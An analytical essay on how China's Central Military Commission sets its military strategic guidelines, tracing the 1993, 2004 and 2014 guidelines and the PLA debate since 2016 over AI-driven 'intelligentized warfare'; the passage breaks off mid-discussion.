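# China's doctrine of informatized local wars and the rise of intelligentized warfare

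## How China sets its military strategy, and the 1993 guideline on high-technology wars

Under the doctrine of informatized local wars, China's armed forces must be ready to fight wars that are limited in area, aims and duration, and in which information technology shapes every part of the fighting. China's leadership adopted the doctrine in 2004 and revised its wording in 2014. Since about 2016, Chinese military writers have argued that artificial intelligence is producing a new kind of warfare, which they call intelligentized. Judging either idea requires knowing who makes military strategy in China and which texts carry the leadership's authority.

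China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party and take their orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that the party's top leader chairs. The Academy of Military Science (AMS), founded in March 1958, is the PLA's main centre for research on theory and doctrine. One of its first tasks was to draft the PLA's own operational doctrine. The official newspaper, PLA Daily, prints announcements from the high command and devotes whole pages to essays on military theory.

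### The guideline and its parts

The CMC sets out how China will fight its next war in a military strategic guideline (军事战略方针), the nearest Chinese equivalent of a national military strategy. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, drew on PLA reference works and textbooks to distinguish four parts. The strategic opponent is the adversary the CMC considers the main threat. The main strategic direction is the geographic centre of the expected conflict, which determines where the PLA deploys and concentrates its preparations. The "basis of preparations for military struggle" describes the kind of war the PLA must be ready for. The basic guiding thought is a set of general principles for conducting operations.

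Fravel regards the basis of preparations as perhaps the core of a guideline. This basis rests on a judgement about the "form of war", the PLA's term for the prevailing way of fighting in a given period. Tanks, aircraft and motor transport set the pace of a mechanized war, while the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons set the pace of an informatized one. If the CMC concludes that the form of war has changed, the PLA's training, equipment and organization may all be wrong for the next conflict.

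Officers do most of the drafting. The CMC has usually given the work to its general office or to the General Staff Department, which served as its staff until a reorganization that began in 2015. Civilians have had little direct part beyond the party leader's approval. The CMC normally adopts the guideline at an enlarged meeting attended by the heads of the services and military regions. The speech introducing it there becomes the main reference text, according to *China's New Military Strategy*, an earlier article by Fravel in China Brief.

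Active defence runs through all of the guidelines and is older than any of them. The government's official definition, in its 2015 defence white paper, combines defence at the strategic level with offence in operations and tactics, and adds the maxim "We will not attack unless we are attacked" (China Daily, *III. Strategic Guideline of Active Defense*, 2015). Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, told officers in October 1980 that active defence included attack, according to a summary of party military documents in Chongqing Daily (2023). The practical meaning has changed a great deal since Mao Zedong's forces retreated before invaders and wore them down with guerrilla tactics. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes how Deng pushed the defensive perimeter outward from the coastal cities, and how his successors extended the idea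 to operations farther from China and to space and computer networks.

The maxim does not define what counts as an attack. This matters most for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, because the move to formal independence that Chinese leaders have wanted to prevent would be a political act rather than a military one.

### Major changes and adjustments

Fravel counts nine guidelines between 1949 and 2014. He calls a change major when it requires the PLA to prepare for war in a new way, as shown by new operational doctrine, a new force structure and new training. The guidelines of 1956, 1980 and 1993 meet this test. The 1964 guideline followed from Mao's intervention in domestic politics, and the others adjusted an existing strategy. The table lists Fravel's guidelines through 1993.

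| Year | Opponent | War to prepare for | Main way of fighting | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | United States | Amphibious assault in the northeast | Positional defence with mobile offence | Major |
| 1960 | United States | Amphibious assault in the northeast | The same, but only north of Shanghai | Adjustment |
| 1964 | United States | Amphibious assault, no fixed direction | Mobile and guerrilla warfare | Imposed by Mao |
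| 1977 | Soviet Union | Armoured and airborne assault from the north | Mobile and guerrilla warfare | Adjustment |
| 1980 | Soviet Union | Armoured and airborne assault from the north | Positional warfare from fixed defences | Major |
| 1988 | None listed | Local wars and military conflicts | None listed | Adjustment |
| 1993 | Taiwan | Local war under high-technology conditions, in the southeast | Joint operations | Major |

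The rows for 1977 and 1980 illustrate the distinction. The opponent, direction and expected attack are the same in both. But in 1980 the CMC gave up "luring the enemy in deep", the plan to retreat and fight on Chinese soil, and told the PLA to hold prepared positions instead. This required infantry, tanks and artillery to fight under one command. The PLA reorganized to do this while shrinking from more than 6 million soldiers in 1979 to 3.2 million in 1987.

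The 1988 guideline followed from Deng's judgement, announced to the CMC in June 1985 along with a cut of one million troops, that a large-scale world war might not come for a fairly long time, so the PLA would more probably face a "local war", one confined to a region and to limited aims. This was a considerable departure from three decades of planning against invasion. But the CMC did not specify how the PLA would fight such a war or what forces it would need, so the guideline changed rather little in practice.

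Fravel argues that China makes major changes to its military strategy when a recent war involving a great power or its clients has revealed a significant shift in how wars are fought, and the party leadership is united enough to leave military affairs to senior officers. When the leaders are split, as they were during the Cultural Revolution and after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, strategy stays the same even when it clearly needs to change.

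### From the Gulf War to Jiang's speech

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In early March, within days of the war's end, the CMC launched a PLA-wide study of it. Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary and CMC chairman, later claimed some of the credit. In a December 2002 speech, *Informationize the Army*, he recalled suggesting that the General Staff and the AMS each hold conferences on the war, which he then attended.

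Iraq's defeat alarmed China because Iraq had fought with the sort of equipment that China relied on. Lai (2016), in *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*, reviews papers by Chinese air-defence specialists from the time. They observed that Iraq's missiles and radars used Soviet technology of the 1960s and 1970s, which the coalition knew well. Jamming, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles disabled Iraq's command and communications system at the outset, leaving the separate batteries almost useless. The specialists asked for better air defences. Jiang, an electrical engineer by training, shared their interest in electronic warfare but also wanted offensive weapons, and in June 1991 he called for more attention to the offensive side of active defence.

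According to Fravel's reconstruction, the CMC had by then concluded that high technology was becoming decisive in battle, that China would probably face a local war like the Gulf War, and that the PLA was badly unprepared for one. Jiang conceded that the gap in weapons was growing in some areas.

Even so, the CMC took a year and a half to act on these conclusions. Fravel attributes the delay to the dispute over economic reform that divided the party after 1989, and to the campaign for political loyalty that occupied the PLA in the same years. Deng won the dispute in the summer of 1992. In October a party congress endorsed his programme, and the party formed a new CMC. Its vice-chairman Zhang Zhen, the 78-year-old head of the PLA's National Defense University, took charge of the new strategy. Zhang Wannian, the chief of the General Staff, set up a working group to answer four questions that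 match the four parts of a guideline almost exactly: whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how.

Participants at a small symposium in Beijing on 4 and 5 December 1992 agreed that the PLA should prepare for high-technology local wars on China's periphery. Zhang Zhen cited the Gulf War as the representative example. They also kept two traditional principles, striking only after the enemy has struck and planning to win with inferior equipment. To make the second principle plausible, Zhang Wannian proposed building "fists" (highly mobile naval, air and missile units that could reach a crisis quickly) and "assassin's maces" (advanced weapons for subduing a stronger enemy). His group finished its report on 31 December, and Jiang used it as the basis for his speech to the enlarged CMC meeting of 13 January 1993.

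In the key sentence, Jiang said that preparations should be based on winning local wars "under modern especially high-technology conditions". According to the official summary in Chongqing Daily, military strategy also had to serve the national development strategy, and the PLA had to improve its quality and its ability to respond to emergencies. Its purpose included deterring war as well as winning it. Jiang also called preventing a major incident of "Taiwan independence" the focal point of military struggle, and Fravel infers from this that the main strategic direction was the southeast.

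Lai and Fravel disagree about how much of the change was due to Taiwan and how much to the Gulf War. Lai puts Taiwan first and describes the speech as gloomy, a response to an imminent threat to the party's claim to rule all of China. Fravel argues that an immediate threat cannot explain the new strategy, because Chinese leaders considered their regional surroundings the "best ever" in 1993. The two accounts are partly compatible because they bear on different parts of the guideline. Concern about Taiwan can account for the choice of opponent and direction, but it does not by itself explain why the CMC described the coming war in terms of high technology. On that point, the documentary record from March 1991 onward fits Fravel's account better. A weakness of his evidence is that much of it comes from the memoirs, biographies and selected works of the men who made the strategy, which official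 presses published years later.

The reforms that followed the 1993 guideline support the label "major". In January 1999 the CMC issued new operations regulations that centred on joint operations by several services. The PLA cut 700,000 troops in two rounds, in 1997 and 2003. The army bore the largest share, shrinking by 19 percent, while the navy and air force each shrank by 11 percent. The PLA also converted many divisions into smaller brigades and introduced new training programmes in 1995 and 2001.

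### What Chinese sources can prove

China has never openly published the content of a guideline at the time of a change, as Wuthnow and Fravel note in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* (2022). Outsiders have to piece it together from texts that vary widely in authority, and they sometimes disagree about the history. For example, Burke and colleagues list a guideline in 1985, but Fravel finds only new instructions on building up the force that year and dates the guideline to 1988.

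The CMC chairman's speech on a new guideline carries the most authority, because the CMC adopts the strategy through it. It is also the hardest source to obtain. Jiang's 1993 speech did not appear openly until 2006, and the official anthology of party military documents contains only its "main part". Some leaders' speeches circulate only inside the PLA. In February 2014, the PLA's political department printed 39 speeches and instructions by Xi Jinping, the CMC chairman since 2012, as *Selected Important Works of Xi Jinping on National Defense*, for internal study by leading officers at regimental level and above. Even when a speech is published, readers can rely on the wording it contains but can't tell from it what the editors removed.

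Reports to party congresses and defence white papers come next. Wuthnow and Fravel class party documents and white papers as authoritative because the leadership speaks through them. They are good evidence of a policy's existence and official name, but they can be late and incomplete. The CMC changed the guideline in June 2004, and the public first learned of it from a white paper that December. These documents also do not usually identify the main strategic direction.

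Textbooks from the Academy of Military Science (AMS) and the National Defense University are far more detailed and less binding. A well-known example is *The Science of Military Strategy* (*战略学*, 2013), which the AMS's strategy department compiled. Its writers probably know the guideline, but they do not set it. In Mulvenon and Finkelstein's *China's Revolution in Doctrinal Affairs*, Finkelstein warns against mistaking teaching materials for operational guidance, which the PLA keeps secret. His example is a National Defense University textbook on campaigns from May 2000, which was probably written while the new operations regulations were still in draft. It leaves joint operations to the end, almost as an afterthought, and omits the campaign principles that the PLA had developed for high-technology local wars. Such a textbook shows how the PLA teaches officers to think about war, which may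 differ from what their orders require.

Signed articles in newspapers and journals rank lowest. A text's authority depends on who is speaking rather than where it appears. PLA Daily carried the February 1999 interview in which the chief of the General Staff presented the new regulations, and that was an official statement. The newspaper also publishes theory pages, and on 8 December 2020 its "Military Forum" page ran an essay urging commanders to master their anger (81.cn, 2020). The essay told of an ancient general who marched out of a besieged city because the enemy had insulted him, and lost his whole army. That essay is clearly not policy, and an article on future warfare by an officer of the same standing has no greater claim to be policy, although it looks more like it. Much of the early writing on intelligentized warfare consists of such articles.

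Such articles are still useful in large numbers. Finkelstein observes that a burst of writing on information operations and new military technology preceded the regulations of 1999, though he cautions that a debate does not show which side the CMC will take. Fravel estimated the date of the 2014 revision from how often the new official phrase appeared in the newspaper.

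## The 2004 guideline and its 2014 revision

The CMC told the PLA in its 1993 guideline to prepare for high-technology war, but did not specify which technology mattered most. PLA authors read the term broadly. One of them, Guo Meichu, listed information technology, new materials, new energy sources, biotechnology, space technology and marine technology in a 2003 book. Ku Li-min, a commander in Taiwan's navy, quotes this definition in a study of China's post-Cold War military guidelines. In 2004 the CMC singled out information technology and rewrote the guideline around it.

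### The meaning of informatization

Informatization (信息化) is the application of information technology to all aspects of military operations. Translators also write "informationization", and official English texts use "informationalization". The term covers the sensors that find a target, the guidance that steers a missile to it, the links between units, and the computers commanders use to plan and give orders.

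Informatized warfare is therefore broader than information warfare (信息战), which means attacking an enemy's information systems and defending one's own, for example by jamming a radar or breaking into a network. In an informatized war, tanks, ships and aircraft still do much of the fighting. But according to You Ji's *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy* (2004), the side with the better information systems should win even when both sides use conventional weapons. You Ji also reports that the PLA divided informatization into three stages, which it called digitalization, systems integration and "intelligentization", and that in 2004 it had not fully entered even the first.

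PLA writers credit the phrase "informatized warfare" to Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, who used it in 1995. According to Ku, they reasoned that nuclear arsenals could already destroy the earth several times over, so more explosive power no longer brought any military advantage. Xu Genchu, then a vice-president of the AMS, similarly argued in 2004 that the mechanical performance of conventional weapons was close to its limit, and that armies would gain more from improving the information that directs those weapons.

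### The guideline of June 2004

Jiang Zemin introduced the new guideline at an enlarged CMC meeting in June 2004. He said the PLA must base its preparations on "winning local wars under informationized conditions". According to Fravel, this reflected an assessment that informatized warfare "will become the basic form of 21st century warfare". As the future tense indicates, Jiang was describing a transition that had begun but was far from complete, and "conditions" was a suitably cautious word for it.

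The main strategic direction was still the southeast, meaning Taiwan. In *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), that December's white paper, the government called the activities of "Taiwan independence" forces the biggest immediate threat to China's sovereignty and promised to crush any major attempt at independence "at any cost". Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (2005) observed that the PLA was frequently holding offensive exercises to prepare for using force against Taiwan and keeping American forces out. Jiang had already made Taiwan the focal point in 1993, so You Ji overstates the difference by contrasting the new strategy, aimed at a war over Taiwan, with a 1993 strategy that only guided peacetime modernization.

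The larger change was that integrated joint operations (一体化联合作战) replaced joint operations as the PLA's main form of operations. Both put two or more services under one command. In *China's Evolving Military Doctrine*, by Li, McVadon and Wang (2006), Nan Li explains how they differ.

In joint operations, each service has its own information system, which runs up and down its chain of command and has few links to the other services. The services coordinate through representatives at one another's headquarters and through a plan that their staffs prepare beforehand, which is hard to change once fighting starts. Aircraft can support ground troops only while a clear line separates the two sides, because pilots could otherwise hit their own troops. Darkness makes cooperation even harder.

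In integrated joint operations, a common network connects the sensors, commanders, weapons and supply units of all the services. If a ground unit runs into enemy armour, a ship, aircraft or missile battery within range can receive the target's position and fire without waiting for a request to pass up through the army and down through the air force. Units adjust to one another continuously instead of following a timetable, small units as well as large ones can fight jointly, and the services start to become less distinct.

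The PLA could not fight this way in 2004. You Ji notes that it had no unified system for command, communications and reconnaissance, and that its services cooperated poorly. Li therefore treats the concept as a goal for the PLA's development. It directed money and attention to the PLA's weakest areas, such as reconnaissance, data links and common technical standards.

The guideline's basic guiding thought was 整体作战，精打制敌, which Fravel translates as "integrated operations, precision strikes to subdue the enemy". (整体, "whole", is a different word from the 一体化 of integrated joint operations.) The 1993 version had been "integrated operations, key-point strikes", so only the second half changed, to specify precision. Ku describes the corresponding tactic, which PLA writers compared to striking acupuncture points. Precision munitions are too expensive to use across a whole battlefield for long, so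 the attacker uses them first on command posts, communications and intelligence centres, then follows up with ordinary firepower once the enemy can no longer coordinate. PLA writers also expected such strikes against their own forces, and recommended decoys and attacks on the power supplies and other supporting systems that precision weapons need.

The guiding thought is less well documented than the rest of the guideline. Fravel takes it from a 2006 National Defense University textbook, whereas Jiang's sentence on local wars comes from his own published speech.

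### Mechanization and informatization together

The white paper gave the PLA's objective as "to win local wars under the conditions of informationalization". Its plan for reaching that objective had to account for China not having finished equipping its forces with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization depends on these, because a data link is of little use without a capable weapon at the end of it. Ku reports that PLA writers described informatization as giving the army eyes, while mechanization still had to supply the fists.

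Western armies had mechanized first and informatized later. According to Li, Chinese planners raised the idea of "leapfrogging" in late 1997 because they feared that following the same order would leave the PLA permanently behind. By the time it had mechanized, the leading armies would have informatized. The government therefore decided to pursue both at once, with mechanization as the foundation and informatization as the driving force.

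According to You Ji, the PLA planned to fit information technology to individual weapons first and then connect the weapons through networks, turning a mechanized force into an informatized one. In the white paper the government listed more immediate measures. The PLA was scrapping some old equipment and upgrading the rest with new electronics and munitions. It was also shrinking to 2.3 million troops by the end of 2005 by cutting poorly equipped army units, while strengthening the navy, the air force and the Second Artillery (the missile force). In August 2003 the CMC had begun a personnel programme to produce officers able to command informatized wars, which the government expected to take one to two decades.

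You Ji doubted that "double construction", as the PLA called the policy, would work, and warned that it might end in a "double loss". Paying for two transformations could strain the economy, and money spent on networks might be wasted if the technical breakthroughs did not come. Many soldiers also had too little education to use the new equipment.

### Kosovo, Iraq and the date of the change

Fravel attributes the 2004 guideline largely to the PLA's study of two American-led wars. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to force its troops out of Kosovo, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in about three weeks. A 2012 AMS textbook says these wars showed the PLA "the vivid realities of local wars under informationized conditions".

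The argument from Kosovo is better documented. In February 2000 Fu Quanyou, the chief of the General Staff, said that the most important aspect of that war was the integrated joint operations of the services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum. The CMC adopted the term "integrated joint operations" four years later. In December 2000 Jiang called informatization the main characteristic of high-technology war. Ku adds a narrower lesson, that a country's commercial networks could become a way into its military ones. NATO bombed the lines that served Yugoslav field units but left most of the civilian telephone and computer systems intact, so American forces could use those systems to attack Yugoslav networks.

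Chinese specialists disagreed about what Iraq had shown. Ku treats the invasion as a model of informatized war, but Lu Jun, a chief scientist at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, classed it as mechanized war supported by information systems. In *China and the US Are Both at the Starting Line of Informatized War*, he classed NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya the same way. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since everyone could see that the Americans' networks had helped them win. It shows that no fixed threshold separates one "form of war" from the next, and that the CMC has some freedom to decide when one has replaced another.

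Other explanations concern motives within China. Li argues that Jiang, who had never served in the PLA, wanted to prove his competence in military affairs and to keep the generals busy with technical questions and out of civilian politics. The PLA gained an argument for larger budgets. Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral writing in the same volume, attributes the modernization mainly to Taiwan. These motives may well have contributed to the new strategy, but they would have suited almost any expensive modernization programme. The foreign wars better explain why the CMC chose information technology and integrated joint operations in particular.

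Sources also disagree on the date of the change. You Ji, writing in November 2004, put it in 2002. Li also says the CMC adopted the "dual-historical task of mechanization and informationization" in late 2002. This date is plausible because on 27 December 2002 Jiang gave the speech published as *Informationize the Army* to an enlarged CMC meeting, the usual setting for a new guideline.

Fravel's evidence for June 2004 is stronger, because he cites the speech in which Jiang explicitly moved the basis of preparations for military struggle to informatized conditions. The dual task is a policy on how to build the force, and Jiang had already set it out at an enlarged CMC meeting in 2000, as Ku notes, so it cannot date the guideline. You Ji wrote a month before the white paper appeared, when outsiders could see the new policy on equipment but had no official statement of the new guideline. The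 leadership most likely settled on informatization between 2000 and 2002 and made it the basis of war preparations in 2004. If so, the invasion of Iraq confirmed a conclusion that the PLA had already largely reached.

### Implementation after 2004

Jiang gave up the CMC chairmanship in September 2004, three months after introducing the guideline, and Hu Jintao succeeded him. The new CMC included the commanders of the services for the first time. Their inclusion was supposed to improve joint command and weaken the army's dominance. In a Taiwanese study of the party meeting that made the change, Chen Chin-ping lists eleven members. Three of them headed the navy, the air force and the Second Artillery. Seven of the others were army generals, so the army still had a majority.

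New doctrine was harder to produce. In 2004 the PLA began drafting combat regulations centred on informatization and outlines for twelve kinds of joint campaign, but Fravel reports that it never issued them. The 1999 regulations, which the CMC had written for the older kind of joint operations, therefore remained the most recent. This is a serious gap because regulations turn a strategic concept into instructions that units can follow.

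Training progressed further. In January 2007, more than a hundred officers spent ten days at the National Defense University discussing how to train for informatized war, according to China Brief's *In A Fortnight*. A new training and evaluation programme took effect in January 2009. Exercises focused on joint operations, first among small tactical units and later at the campaign level. Informatization met little resistance in theoretical writing. CIRA's *The Role of Informatization in the People's Liberation Army under Hu Jintao* (2014) describes it as a central guiding principle of military theory and doctrine in those years.

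The command system had changed least. Four army-dominated general departments still ran the PLA from Beijing, and seven military regions administered the forces in the provinces. In December 2013, Xi Jinping said the PLA had explored joint command but admitted that the problems "have not been fundamentally resolved".

### The 2014 revision

A month before Xi's remark, the party's Central Committee had called for the PLA to "enrich and improve" its strategic guideline. The government confirmed the change in a May 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*. The PLA's task was now "winning informationized local wars" (打赢信息化局部战争). The CMC had deleted four characters, 条件下的 ("under conditions of"). An AMS researcher told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that information was no longer just an important condition of warfare and now played "a dominant role" in it.

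The new phrase belongs to the 2014 revision, though English-language accounts sometimes attach it to the 2004 guideline. They may do so partly because the 2004 white paper had already mentioned "winning an informationalized war" as a long-term aim, in a chapter on building the armed forces. At that time, however, the PLA had to be ready for a local war under informatized conditions.

PLA Daily provides the best evidence for the date of the revision. In a 2015 article for China Brief, Fravel counted fifty appearances of "winning informationized local wars" in the newspaper, 38 of them since mid-August 2014. The first of the 38 was in a 21 August article about a General Staff document on realistic training. In the same months, the newspaper used the 2004 formula only thirteen times, and never in connection with an official decision. Fravel concluded that the CMC had probably revised the guideline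 in the summer of 2014. The twelve earlier appearances show that PLA writers used the phrase before it became official.

The table compares the three guidelines. The wording of the guiding thought for 2014 is Fravel's reading of the white paper.

| | 1993 | 2004 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War to prepare for | Local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions | Local wars under informatized conditions | Informatized local wars |
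| Main form of operations | Joint operations | Integrated joint operations | Integrated joint operations |
| Guiding thought | Integrated operations, key-point strikes | Integrated operations, precision strikes to subdue the enemy | Information dominance, precision strikes on strategic points, joint operations to gain victory |
| Main direction | Southeast (Taiwan) | Southeast (Taiwan) | Taiwan, apparently extended to the Western Pacific |

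The new guiding thought (信息主导，精打要害，联合制胜) begins with information, which the earlier versions did not mention. The revision also gave the sea more prominence than earlier guidelines had given any single domain. In the white paper, the government called for preparations for "maritime military struggle", citing territorial disputes in nearby waters and China's growing interests overseas. The navy, which already defended the waters near China, would also protect distant sea routes. Taiwan nevertheless remained a priority. Wang Hongguang, a retired lieutenant general, wrote of a "Taiwan Strait-Western Pacific" direction but still described the strait as the "nose of the ox", the point by which one leads the whole animal.

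In 2015 Fravel attributed the revision to the CMC's assessments that the form of war had changed and that threats at sea had grown. He relied on the white paper, in which the government said war was moving faster towards informatization and pointed to long-range, precise, "smart" and unmanned weapons. In his 2018 article he argued instead that warfare had not changed significantly between 2004 and 2014, and that the CMC had changed the wording mainly to justify reorganizing the PLA. He treated the greater stress on the sea as a separate and secondary matter.

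The leadership announced that reorganization, the largest in the PLA's history, in November 2015. Five theatre commands replaced the seven military regions. The CMC broke up the four general departments into fifteen smaller bodies under its direct control, and for the first time gave the army its own headquarters, like the other services. It also made the missile force a full service, set up a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and cut 300,000 troops. These steps addressed the joint command problem Xi had complained about and supported a form of operations the PLA had adopted ten years earlier.

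The later reading fits the sequence of events better. The Central Committee asked for a new guideline and for reform of the military leadership in the same document of November 2013. CNAS's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019) points out that the government then previewed the reforms in its 2015 white paper. The main form of operations also stayed the same, which would be odd if the CMC had concluded that war had changed. The first reading is the reason the government gave in public, while the second is an inference about motive, and both could be partly right. Chinese officers may sincerely have believed that information had become dominant and also have found the belief useful for overcoming resistance to reform. Fravel himself warns that the sources on the 2004 and 2014 changes are sparse.

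In 2019 the CMC adopted another guideline, for what Xi calls the "new era". Wuthnow and Fravel compared its terminology with the 2014 guideline's, component by component, and found little new beyond the name.

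## How PLA writers moved from informatized to intelligentized warfare

In 2014 the CMC told the PLA to prepare for informatized local wars. Within two years, PLA writers were arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) was about to change the form of war again. Their name for the new form, intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), spread from newspaper essays into party policy between 2016 and 2020.

### Early uses of the word

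The word "intelligentization" (智能化) is older than the idea of intelligentized warfare. You Ji reported in 2004 that the PLA used it for the last of informatization's three stages. In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin, who directed the General Staff's informatization department, gave almost the same sequence in the journal *China Military Science*: digitalization, then networking, then intelligentization. The American analyst Elsa Kania quotes him in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). In this scheme, intelligentization meant that the PLA's networks would process information as well as carry it, and did not yet refer to a different kind of war.

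Strategists at the AMS did not expect one either. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, they named materials, energy and information as the three essentials of war. Mechanized armies had used the first two to destroy people and equipment. According to Iida in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), the AMS expected information to matter most in future wars, with cyberattacks and other non-physical means paralysing the enemy's chain of command. In the 2015 white paper, the government applied 智能化 only to weapons. The official English version translates the term as "smart" rather than "intelligentized", which hides the link to later texts.

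Pang Hongliang went further in "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" (PLA Daily, 28 January 2016), one of the earliest articles to treat intelligentization as a revolution in its own right. PLA Daily was using the full phrase "intelligentized warfare" in headlines by early 2017, which fits the judgement of Masaaki Yatsuzuka, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), that the phrase came into common use around then.

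### American programmes and a game of Go

Pang and other early writers were watching the United States. In November 2014 its defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced what became the "Third Offset", an effort to restore America's military lead through new technology, including AI and autonomous systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* describes how Chinese academics and officers discussed adjusting their own modernization in response. Yatsuzuka cites a December 2017 commentary in PLA Daily that warned about a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian plan for military robots.

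In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to calculate them all, so many people had thought the game required human judgement. PLA theorists held a workshop on the match and on AI in military command, and China Military Science published a summary that spring. According to Kania, influential PLA strategists took the result as proof that a machine could do the complex analysis commanders do in war.

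Pang's article appeared about six weeks before the match, so the match cannot have been the origin of the concept. It probably enlarged the audience and moved attention from smart weapons to command. In August 2016 the CMC's Joint Staff Department called in the party journal Qiushi for the PLA to use AI in command decisions. In March 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, said that the world was entering "the era of intelligentization" and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Neither statement changed the guideline, but both came from bodies directly under the CMC and so carried more weight than the essays.

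### From essays to party policy

At the party congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster development of an intelligent military, and the debate in the PLA grew quickly afterwards. The government's white paper of July 2019 described war as "evolving in form towards informationized warfare" and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", in Iida's translation. The Chinese phrase translated as "on the horizon", 初现端倪, means that the first signs have appeared, which is slightly stronger than the English. Even so, the white paper described the shift to informatized war as still under way.

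Xi next turned to how China builds its forces, calling at a Politburo study session in July 2020 for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The Central Committee put the formula into its proposal for the 2021–2025 five-year plan, published that November. Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the CMC, explained in People's Daily that mechanization was the basis, informatization led, and intelligentization gave the direction. On the day his article appeared, the defence ministry announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization, though the government had called that task unfinished in the white paper sixteen months earlier. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020) translates these statements.

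The formula extends the earlier policy of pursuing mechanization and informatization together. PLA Daily justified adding a third element by saying that machines had become harder to design and control, and that networks were producing more data than anyone could sort into true and false. It argued that mechanization and informatization could not easily solve these problems by themselves, but that AI might. If so, the PLA would lose time by completing informatization before starting on AI.

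Wu Zhizhong, an AMS researcher, admitted that the PLA's intelligentization had "just started" and that its mechanization and informatization were still insufficient. But he thought China lagged less in technology than it had in earlier military revolutions, which the West had led. This repeats the leapfrogging argument of 1997, with AI in place of information technology. You Ji warned in 2004 that two simultaneous transformations might end in a "double loss", and that warning applies at least as much to pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

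At the next party congress, in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligentized warfare" and to develop unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster. The paired phrase has since become common. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, new PLA regulations on theoretical work direct researchers to find out how armies win "informatized and intelligentized warfare". Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarizes a January 2026 PLA Daily article on the same subject. The pairing lets the leadership promote the new concept without deciding whether it has replaced the old one.

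### The argument from technology

In 2018, Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined intelligentized warfare as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies ...". Li Minghai, of the same university, defined it as integrated warfare that relies on the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices) and uses intelligent weapons and corresponding methods in every domain. These include the cognitive domain, meaning the perceptions and will of the people involved.

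The government's 2019 white paper lists quantum information, big data and cloud computing alongside AI, and some foreign analysts add hypersonic weapons and biotechnology. A looser definition makes it easier to say that intelligentized war has already begun.

The case for expecting such a war has five steps:

1. Advances in science and technology produce new weapons.
2. New weapons make armies change their organization, methods and theories.
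3. These changes eventually produce a new form of war.
4. AI is an advance large enough to do this.
5. The power that masters AI first will set the rules of the next war.

Li Shijiang's group used history to argue for the first four steps, as Iida recounts. Gunpowder ended the dominance of the old infantry and cavalry, and the steam engine opened an age of mechanization that led to warships, tanks and aircraft. Li Minghai reached the same conclusion through a recognizably Marxist economic argument that people fight as they produce. Handcraft gave them spears and swords, industry gave them tanks, and the information industry gave them informatized war. Li Minghai concluded that intelligentized war must follow once AI replaces the human brain in calculation and becomes the main means of production. The fifth step comes from Wang Li, a researcher at China Electronics Technology Group, who wrote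 in 2017 that the first power to achieve a technological breakthrough could dictate the rules of war.

The history supports the first two steps well enough, but it doesn't establish how long they take. Cavalry fought on for centuries after the invention of gunpowder, and tanks, which used a different kind of engine, appeared well over a hundred years after the first practical steam engines. An officer could accept the whole sequence and still not know whether to prepare for intelligentized war in 2030 or in 2080. The earlier Chinese disagreement about whether the Iraq war was mechanized or informatized showed that the third step also lacks a threshold.

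Wang's claim that the first mover sets the rules is the weakest. Kania points out that the Soviet Union was the first to recognize what information technology would do to war and to form concepts for it, yet the United States had the technology and gained the advantage. The claim is also awkward for China. Li Minghai, in an article for Global Times written in about 2018, called the American military the front-runner in intelligentized warfare and said it was using AI to create the winning rules of the next war. If Wang is right, China would have to fight by those rules. Li's answer was "overtaking on the bend", a racing metaphor common in PLA writing, in which the runner-up passes the leader when the course changes direction. This requires the leader's advantage to be temporary, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim.

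Some PLA writers thought the race to adopt military AI was itself dangerous. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) compared military AI to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act sensibly for themselves and both end up worse off. No major power dares to fall behind, so each adopts systems that it cannot yet make robust or predictable. Enemies will try to corrupt the data these systems depend on, and several AI systems on one battlefield may interfere with each other. AI also leaves less time to respond, which gives each side more reason to strike first, so on this view the belief that the first mover wins is dangerous whether or not it is true.

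PLA writers have recently discussed "new quality combat forces", the term for units built around new technologies. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports that they warn against measuring modernization by technology alone, because the PLA still lacks enough people who are both technically competent and politically reliable.

### A new form of war or a stage of the old one

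PLA writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new form of warfare or only informatized warfare improved by AI. If it is a new form, the CMC has grounds to rewrite the guideline, which can otherwise keep "informatized local wars."

Li Shijiang's group and Li Minghai see intelligentized war as a break from informatized war. They write that it follows informatized war as informatized war followed mechanized war, and Li Minghai expects "disruptive change".

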